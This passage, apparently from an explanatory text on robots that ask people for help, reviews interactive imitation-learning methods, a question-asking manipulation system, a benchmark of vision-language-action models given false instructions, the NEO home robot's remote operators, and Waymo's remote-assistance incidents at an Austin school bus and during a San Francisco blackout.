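C is the average number of takeovers per attempt at the task, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the number of steps the person controls in each takeover. If L is 20 steps, four takeovers of 5 steps each give a burden of 4 × (20 + 5) = 100, while a single takeover of 30 steps gives 50. The single takeover halves the burden even though the person steers for longer, which is why the limit on handing control back to the robot is stricter.

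In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods, with training starting from 30 recorded demonstrations. SafeDAgger gives the person control when it predicts that the policy's movement would differ from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but returns control to the robot later. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the person watches and decides when to take over. The last two columns give averages per successful attempt during training.

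| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | not tested | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy from the fewest takeovers, but the person steered for more than twice as long as with any of the others. By the burden formula, it was less work for the person than LazyDAgger only if each switch took more than about 52 steps, which is half the length of an attempt. The extra steering gave the policy more to learn from, so the better triggers probably account for some of the gain but may not account for all of it. A version without the test for unfamiliar situations collected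 35.1 steps of human control per attempt and succeeded only 49 times in 100.

Ten people then had three simulated robots to look after at once and a card-matching game to play. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots all the time, so they couldn't play.

| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
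| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger, which ask a person for help, got more done than robots using HG-DAgger, which a person has to watch for trouble. But asking for help wasn't enough by itself. Robots using LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger also ask, yet LazyDAgger's only matched HG-DAgger's, and SafeDAgger's did worse. People using ThriftyDAgger still spent 179 of the session's 350 time steps steering one of their three robots. At that rate, six robots would take up all of one person's time, and robots would have to wait for help well before there were six.

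A real surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10, and a policy trained only on demonstrations in none. When a person could help, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded every time, and the person took over in fewer than half the attempts. Each policy handled only one task, and current policies are much larger, but designers still have to choose what triggers a handover and allow for the effort of switching control.

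### A person who decides when to step in

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues let the person decide when to take over. They argue that people respond badly to sudden demands for control, especially when the machine is moving fast, and do better when they choose the moment themselves. In their setup, a person watches a one-tenth-scale model car drive around a track. When the car is about to skid or hit a wall, the person takes over, steers it back and lets go.

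HG-DAgger works this way too, but learns only from the steps in which the person is steering. Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, also learns from the rest. While the person lets the car drive itself, the program treats the car's choices as good enough. When the person takes over, it marks the previous 15 steps, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car learns both to avoid the wall and to recover after nearly hitting it.

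On a sharp right turn, a real car trained only to copy full demonstrations was still crashing after 1,680 recorded steps. With HG-DAgger, the car stopped crashing after 223 steps of human steering, and with Expert Intervention Learning it stopped after 311. But HG-DAgger's car swerved a lot, presumably because it had mostly seen a person making emergency corrections. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. The extra information used by Expert Intervention Learning therefore made the driving smoother but did not stop the crashes sooner.

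How readily the person steps in also affects how well the controller learns. In simulation, a car learned more slowly when an expert took over at the slightest fault, because it never made the mistakes it could have learned from. It learned nothing from an expert who hardly ever took over.

The method treats a lack of intervention as approval, as the melon system did when a person only corrected the robot's marks. Someone who looks away for three seconds may teach the car that drifting towards the wall is fine. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising takes alertness, but they left studying how tiring it is for later. It is reasonable for one person to watch one car for an hour. With several robots, or a chore that lasts all afternoon, the robots themselves have to notice when something is going wrong.

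### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

ThriftyDAgger's robot can only ask a person to take over. If someone tells it to put a cup in "a bin" and there are two bins, taking over the arm to show which one takes more work than saying so. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) combine a trained policy with questions, so that the robot can ask a question when a short answer is enough. The system works through four steps before each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing.

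1. The policy proposes ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras would show, works out where each sequence would lead.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, for instance that the cup ends up in the left bin. The program merges outcomes that mean the same and adds "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model scores the options against the instruction, and conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, removes those that are too unlikely.

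What the robot does depends on what is left.

| Options left | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One outcome | carries out the movement |
| Two or more options | asks what the person wants, then checks again |
| Only "none of the above" | asks the person to take the controls |

This method draws every option from actions the policy would take, so the person can also see from the list what the policy can't do. KnowNo instead assumes that the robot can perform whichever action the person picks.

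In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a person tells the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". Suppose all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly will strongly favour that hole, since most people are right-handed and no movement leads to the other one. The program therefore has the model first list what the person might mean, then score the options for each meaning. If the model gives a 60% chance to the right hole and 40% to the left (invented figures), "none of the above" gets the 40%. Both options stay on the list, so the robot asks the person which hole they mean. If the person turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a correction. The robot asks first because a question takes little effort to answer and may make the correction unnecessary.

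The calibration is also more cautious than KnowNo's, because it is designed to keep every acceptable option on the list instead of at least one. The robot will therefore ask more often, which is useful if the person cares which option it picks but otherwise a nuisance.

After a correction, a small additional network learns the difference between what the person did and what the policy would have done. The robot applies this adjustment to half of its future proposals and leaves the rest unchanged, so that it keeps the abilities it already had. The designer then has to recalibrate because the proposals have changed.

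The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that put a cup into a "clean" or a "dirty" bin. They calibrated it on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In 10 of the 40 clear calibration cases, none of the ten proposals placed the cup as instructed, so the case in the third row of the table above was not rare. The original policy put the cup in the right place in 35% of trials. The next table gives the results for 20 ambiguous instructions.

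| Method | Right outcome | Wrong movement | Asked for help instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a proposal without calibration | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Calibrated, can ask questions | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Calibration and questions cut wrong movements from eight to two. Learning from corrections then produced more right outcomes, but it also raised wrong movements from two to four, because the robot no longer asked for help in any of the 20 trials. On clear instructions, right outcomes rose from 17 to 18 and wrong movements from one to two. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the robot performed better before it learned from corrections whenever a wrong movement is more than two and a half times as bad as a request for help, which is probably true for a full glass but probably not for a plastic cup.

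The system also took less of people's time than two methods that only correct movements. For the cup, people controlled the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when copies of the policy disagree, much like ThriftyDAgger's first test. Disagreement is a poor sign of trouble in this task, since there are many good ways to grasp a cup. When the arm had to fit a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. The new system's figures slightly understate the time people spent, because Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of human control, and reading and answering one surely takes longer.

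After learning, the new system succeeded in 85% of the cup trials, compared with about 53% for the method in which a person watched and 45% for EnsembleDAgger. The other two methods couldn't ask questions or choose among ten proposals, so the gap is weak evidence of which method's corrections were more useful.

The procedure also relies on the world model. If the model predicts that the cup will land upright but the cup tips over, the later steps will approve a bad movement. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut on a peg, final success was 70% on clear instructions and 65% on ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues blame the failures on the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

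### Instructions that assume something false

A clear instruction can still make no sense, such as a request to fetch a mug that isn't there. The robot should then say so, or at least stop. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on this in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They took 40 simulated tasks that the models could usually do, made part of each instruction false without changing the scene, and checked whether the robot completed the original task anyway. The table shows averages over the eight models, and its examples are invented.

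| What is wrong | Example | Success with a valid instruction | Original task completed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | open the drawer and keep it shut | 91% | 70% |
| An object is missing | put the teapot on the plate (no teapot) | 90% | 64% |
| A position is wrong | take the bowl left of the plate (it is on the right) | 90% | 51% |
| The action is impossible | put the cabinet in the bowl | 92% | 47% |

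The models mostly act. One of the most capable, π0.5, completed the original task in 94% of trials with a self-contradictory instruction, compared with 95% when the instruction was valid. It seems to have recognised the scene and done what one usually does there. (All the models ran in versions prepared for this set of tasks, which may have made the habit stronger than it would be in a robot trained on more varied instructions.)

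OpenVLA's completion rate fell from 79% to 23%, but this doesn't show that it gave up the task, because a robot can keep trying and still fail. Hou and colleagues therefore compared its movements with those it made under a valid instruction. Even in trials where it could do the valid task but failed the false one, OpenVLA covered on average 69% of its usual approach to the object. Its movements were only 37% smaller, though this was the largest reduction of any model. The researchers use the term *failed persistence* for cases where the robot keeps trying and then misses. Individual trials varied a lot, so some of the failures may have been closer to stopping.

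In the test, these models produced only movements, not words, so they couldn't ask questions, and the closest they could come to refusing was to stand still. None did so consistently. Telling them to check the instruction first didn't help much. With that warning, π0-FAST completed 21 percentage points fewer of the false tasks, but also 39 points fewer of the valid ones. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work by Hsieh and others that trained such a model to detect false assumptions and correct them in words before moving, so the ability can be added, but it doesn't come automatically with skill at the task.

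Yuan and colleagues' outside check might catch some of these cases, because an instruction about a missing teapot should leave "none of the above" as the only option. The robot would then ask the person to take the controls and show it how to move the teapot. A designer would need to make the robot report what it can't find instead.

### A home robot with a remote operator

NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, brings this kind of help into people's homes. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, lists it at $20,000. According to the announcement, NEO can open doors and fetch things by itself, and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. The order page, 1X's *NEO*, gives laundry as an example and says owners can also control the robot themselves remotely, with an app and a virtual-reality device.

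NEO's owner starts a session, usually before the chore begins. In ThriftyDAgger, by contrast, the robot asks in the middle of a task, and in Expert Intervention Learning someone is already watching. According to the company, the owner has to consent each time an operator connects and can end the session at any moment. Lights around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected, so that other people in the room can tell.

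The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones, so a buyer may want to ask whether the operator can also hear the room.

Owners can limit this in several ways. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app for setting the hours when operators may take control, and a promise to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear. Owners can also mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as off limits. Ynetnews reports that the robot won't enter these rooms under remote control, while The Robot Report says it will never enter them. If The Robot Report is right, an owner who marks the bathroom off limits to keep operators out can't have the robot clean it either.

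Blurring faces leaves most of a home in view. An operator finding the right heart tablets must read the label, and so learns what the owner takes. A camera on the wall raises some of the same privacy questions, but an operator can also use a robot to open drawers. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an assurance that the company doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. It also reports a Reddit user's worry that police with a warrant could have an operator search the house while the owner is out.

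These sessions take an operator's time, but they also give 1X data for training its robots. Ynetnews quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". Designers of the research systems treat requests as a burden and try to reduce them, whereas 1X has a reason to want the sessions, and this interest can conflict with the owner's privacy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, has also told customers that most tasks will need remote control to train its robots.

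It is hard to establish how much of the work operators do. In February, Merritt (2026) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO still needed help, and OODAloop reported that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. In July, Vargas (2026) described new hands with a sense of touch in *Home robots can already walk*, but thought the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. By late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described NEO in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) as on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset.

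If NEO becomes more capable, operators who supervise whole booked sessions will see more of the home than they need to. Suppose folding the laundry takes two hours and the robot is stuck for 12 minutes of that time. An operator called only when the robot is stuck would see the home for 12 minutes instead of two hours. With this approach, the owner can't know beforehand when the operator will be looking. The hours set in the app could solve this if the owner allowed calls between two and four o'clock and the robot made them only when it had to. The robot would have to detect reliably that it was stuck, and 1X would need an operator free at that moment.

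## A robotaxi that asked whether a school bus had active signals

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs driverless taxis that contact a remote operator only to ask questions. On 12 January 2026, one of these cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked an operator whether the bus had its signals on. The operator wrongly said no, and the car drove past while students were boarding.

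### Who answers the car

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote operators. All seven replied, including Waymo and Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. Waymo also published a short account, *Advice, not control* (2026).

According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous. Software passes the request to an available operator, called a remote assistance agent, who is certified to answer that type. The easiest requests are checks on whether a car is clean or occupied. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Agents don't watch particular cars, so an agent's next request may come from a different car. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

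This is *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, the distant person controls the vehicle directly. Tesla allows this at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, though it has built a tool that is close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a senior agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

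In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Roughly half of Waymo's agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Its cars were making about 400,000 trips a week, or 34 for each hour that an agent was on duty. This staffing is enough only if requests are short and don't all arrive together, as happened when San Francisco had a blackout.

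Waymo gives the median one-way transmission delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. It may also ask as an extra check when it could confidently proceed.

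The car can also delay or reject the advice it gets. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path.

Agents need a driving licence and a clean driving record, and they take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. They must pass a certification test for each type of request and recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. Waymo measures how often agents are correct and how long they take. It has reason to track speed, but doing so may encourage agents to hurry even when the car is safely stopped at the kerb or behind a stop line.

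In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme's training and procedures against the industry's guide to good practice, and confirmed that the agents were assisting and not driving. Waymo's letter gives no figures for how often agents answer each type of question correctly, which a designer would also want to know.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety changes. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to help reconstruct the event.

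At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo Jaguar coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places it behind the bus, but the NTSB says it was travelling in the opposite direction.) Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the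 stop arms were still out.

The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without crashing. The other five presumably had human drivers, so until the Waymo got its answer, it did better than most of the traffic.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said what the agent saw. A live video, a short clip and a single picture could each lead to a different mistake. A still picture can catch a flashing light while it is off. Cars overtaking the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms from the Waymo's cameras. The agent might also have seen other drivers carry on and concluded that the signals were off, or may simply have pressed the wrong button. The preliminary report also omits the car's confidence level, how long the agent took and what else was on the agent's screen.

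The NTSB opened its investigation in January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB has since added another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

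### One question about two facts

The car's question covers both whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "yes" confirms both, but a "no" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that it is one with its signals off.

It matters which fact the agent rejected, even though the car may drive on in either case, because the car probably had much better evidence for one fact than the other. Suppose it had put the probability that the vehicle was a school bus at 99.9%, and agents are right 98% of the time. If an agent said that the vehicle was not a school bus, the probability that it was one would still be about 95%. The car could infer that the agent had probably misread the picture, and ask someone else. A single "no" to the combined question doesn't show which fact the agent rejected, so the car would miss this warning, and an engineer who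 read the log later couldn't tell whether agents need training on buses or on lights.

"Active signals" is itself a combination, since this bus had both flashing lights and stop arms. An agent who looks at the lights in an unlucky frame may answer without checking the arms. The prompt could instead show three lines, each with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell":

- Is this a school bus?
- Are its red lights flashing?
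- Is a stop arm out?

The car would stay stopped if the agent saw either signal. If agents missed the lights and the arms 2% of the time each, independently, they would miss both once in 2,500 cases. The real rate would be higher, because a passing van can hide the lights and arms together. Three answers also take longer than one, but a few extra seconds are acceptable when the car has already stopped for a bus.

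Unlike the intruder question from Fong's surveillance robot, the prompt that the NTSB quotes doesn't include what will happen after the answer. Waymo could add to the prompt that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "no", which might lead the agent to look again before answering.

### An answer that ended a safe stop

The Waymo car was stationary when it asked about the bus's signals, and a mistaken "no" was dangerous because it sent the car past a bus that children were boarding. A mistaken "yes" would have kept the car waiting for perhaps another minute, until the bus folded in its arms and left. Fong's rover was also stationary when it asked about a rock, and a mistaken "yes" only kept it where it was.

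While the car waits, it blocks a lane, and another driver may run into it or swerve around it. If it has mistaken a parked yellow lorry for a school bus, it could wait indefinitely unless someone helps. But a real school bus will normally drive off, so the car could have stayed put and asked only if the bus was still there after several minutes.

The expected-cost rule from the medicine example also supports waiting. Suppose we assign invented penalties of 1 for waiting and 1,000 for passing a bus with active signals. If the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and it always obeys an agent who is right 98% of the time, its average penalty is 18.9, compared with 1 if it just waits. Almost all of the 18.9 comes from the 1.8% of cases in which the signals are on and the agent misses them.

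### Weighing the answer against the car's own evidence

The car had stopped for the bus, so it already had some evidence that the signals might be on. It should use Bayes' rule to combine an agent's answer with its own estimate. If p is the car's probability that the signals are active before it gets an answer, and h is the chance that an agent answers correctly whether or not they are active, then after a "no" the probability becomes p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h].

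P(active | "no") = p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

If a robotaxi makes 1,000 stops at which it is 90% sure that a school bus's signals are active, and its confidence is well calibrated, the signals are active at 900 stops and off at 100. Agents who are right 98% of the time will wrongly answer "no" at 18 of the 900 and correctly answer "no" at 98 of the 100. The signals are therefore active at 18 of the 116 stops where agents answer "no", or about 16%.

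If the car is 99% sure, the signals are active at 990 of 1,000 stops and off at 10. Agents answer "no" wrongly about 20 times and correctly about 10 times, so when an agent says the signals are off, they are on 67% of the time. Even a very good agent's "no" is more likely to be wrong than right, because the signals are off at so few stops.

| Car's estimate that the signals are active | After one "no" | After "no" from two independent agents |
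|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

How low the chance of active signals must be before the car moves depends on how much worse it is to pass an active bus than to wait. If passing is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only if the chance is below 0.1%. A car that began with a 90% chance of active signals should obey a single "no" only if passing is less than about six times as bad as waiting. For a car that began at 99%, the limit is one and a half times. A designer might think 1,000 is too high, but is unlikely to set the penalty that low.

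The designer can use the same arithmetic to decide when the car should ask. At 1,000 to 1, the car can go without asking if it puts the probability that the signals are active below 0.1%. Between 0.1% and about 4.7%, it needs a "no" from one agent before it can go. Above 4.7%, one agent's answer can't justify moving, so the car should wait or ask several people. With two independent agents, the upper limit rises to about 71%.

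The agents would have to be independent, though. Two people looking at the same badly timed picture will tend to make the same mistake, so the second should get a new picture or another camera. As in the medicine example, the car and the agent may also make the same mistake, for instance if glare on the windscreen camera misleads both. The 98% figure is invented, and the real one may be lower for this kind of question, because the car resolves most of its requests before an agent responds, which probably leaves the agents with the harder cases.

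Nobody outside the investigation knows what probability the car assigned to the bus having active signals. It may have stopped at a probability of only 3%, since stopping is the sensible precaution, and in that case it would have been reasonable for it to proceed after the agent answered "no". Passing the bus would still have been wrong, but the fault would lie more in the car's failure to recognize two extended stop arms in daylight than in how it used the agent's answer.

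### Why the car didn't reject the answer

Waymo wrote in its letter that its vehicles' ability to reject advice is fundamental to its safety model. All seven companies made a similar claim about their vehicles. Zoox, for instance, told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Such a veto works well when the agent suggests a path. The agent draws a path around a parked lorry, and the car's sensors check whether anything is in the way. In Waymo's example, the car could detect the cyclist itself, whatever path the agent had drawn.

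Checking the agent's answer works less well for a question about perception, because the car asks when it is unsure what it sees. It can reject a mistaken "no" only if it keeps its own probability and combines it with the agent's answer, or if it sees the signals more clearly as it gets closer. Checking for collisions isn't enough, because driving on may be illegal even when the road ahead is empty, since a child could step out from behind the bus.

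A designer could add a check that runs after the car receives an answer. The stop arms stayed out as the Waymo car set off and drew level with the bus, so a car that kept checking for them could have stopped again as soon as it recognised one. Waymo says its cars do keep validating suggestions and respond if the surroundings change. But in Austin the surroundings had not changed and the answer had been wrong from the start, so a check only for changes would not catch the error.

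Someone checking a machine's marks on melons may accept them too easily, but in Austin the person rejected a robotaxi's correct suggestion, and the robotaxi acted on the person's answer. Waymo could reduce both kinds of error by checking again when the person and the robotaxi disagree.

### Senator Markey's findings

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) draws on the companies' replies and on follow-up questions. It has five main findings:

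- All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators help.
- Only Waymo uses operators outside the United States.
- Only Waymo has a large share of operators without a US driving licence.
- Delays vary between companies, and no federal standard limits them.
- The Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

The last point is the strongest, and the Bayes example shows why letting the car reject advice isn't enough by itself. Markey's office asks why the car followed the answer, which is also the most useful question for a designer.

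The findings on location and licences are less relevant to the Austin case. The agent who answered was in Michigan and presumably had an American licence, since Waymo requires its agents to be licensed. Markey's concern about agents in the Philippines may still be reasonable, because rules for school buses differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and that they don't handle the most complex tasks. Comparing the error rates of US and overseas agents on the same questions would help test his concern.

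The office collected these one-way delays:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

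Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 35 miles per hour covers nearly five metres in that time, so a remote driver would be reacting to an outdated view of the road. This is less of a concern for remote assistance, because the agent isn't steering. In Austin, the car was stationary and the bus was still loading, so an extra tenth of a second would hardly have mattered unless the agent was looking at a picture from before the signals came on. The delay in receiving the picture probably matters less than the time an agent takes to look at it properly, which Waymo gives only as a matter of seconds.

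Companies also plan for when nobody answers. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the motorway, and Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. These measures don't help when someone gives a prompt, confident answer that is wrong.

Waymo says the number of times its agents help is confidential and would be misleading, because its cars send many requests that they then resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that changed what a car did, or the share of those answers that were wrong. Waymo already audits its agents for correctness. As a hypothetical example, if agents gave 1,000 such answers a day and 98% were right, cars would act on 20 wrong answers a day. The real figures aren't known outside the company.

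Waymo's letter reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. That record includes the effects of any mistakes the agents made, so it is evidence that their mistakes rarely cause serious harm. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also said its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. But crash figures don't include cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

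Senator Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate how the companies use remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote operators' location, delays and qualifications and require companies to report on their use of these operators (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A rule on location or transmission delay would probably not have prevented the Austin incident. Reporting requirements might help more if they covered operators' wrong answers and how the vehicles responded to them.

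### The earlier software fault and the open recall query

Before January, Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed not to hold up buses. After the change, when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was out.

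Waymo identified the fault in October, updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. As Waymo describes the fault, the cars reached the wrong conclusion without asking remote assistance. On East Oltorf Street, two months after the update, the car stopped, asked about the bus's signals, and moved only after a person had answered.

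The update may not have been enough. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, some of them after the update, and had asked Waymo to stop operating when students use the buses.

Waymo filed its recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a recall query (a review of an earlier recall) covering 2,895 of Waymo's cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points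 out that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority is.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but not every illegal pass leads to a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the software fault, in September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

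NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer, and that number would affect the remedy. Waymo would need to correct its prediction software again if the software was still wrongly predicting what buses were about to do. But better predictions would make little difference if agents were telling the cars that active signals were off. In that case, Waymo would have to change the question, the picture sent with it or the car's response to a "no".

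## Robotaxis that all asked at once during a blackout

On 20 December 2025, about three weeks before an agent gave the wrong answer in Austin, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars sent so many requests about the dark lights that remote assistance agents fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

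The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services, asked Waymo what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also asks an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. The cars resolve most of their requests before an agent responds, but they wait for an answer to this one.

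### From noon to evening

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. Smart Cities Dive reports that the power company, PG&E, dates the start of the outage to 1:09 p.m. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the peak about two hours later. The sequence below combines these sources.

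| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars start to detect dark signals |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
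| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of incidents to the city peak |

Requests didn't surge until about two hours after the outage peaked, and Waymo doesn't explain the delay. The sun set just before five that day, so unlit intersections may have been harder for the cars to assess. Traffic may also have built up over the afternoon.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, though not all at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could therefore usually get across, but the figure doesn't show how many of them needed an agent's answer first.

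Waymo also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The commission's definition covers cars that can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says only a manual review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. Some cars were stuck in congestion or behind another vehicle. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to retrieve the car in at most 64 cases. The total doesn't show how long each stop lasted.

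On 9 January, Waymo declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released these figures three weeks later.

### What the city recorded

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. One ordinary Saturday is a weak basis for comparison, and people caught in a blackout may be quicker to report a stationary robotaxi. But city staff had little time to write reports during an emergency, so SFMTA believes the records miss many cases. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city found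 at least four.

In the most serious case, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

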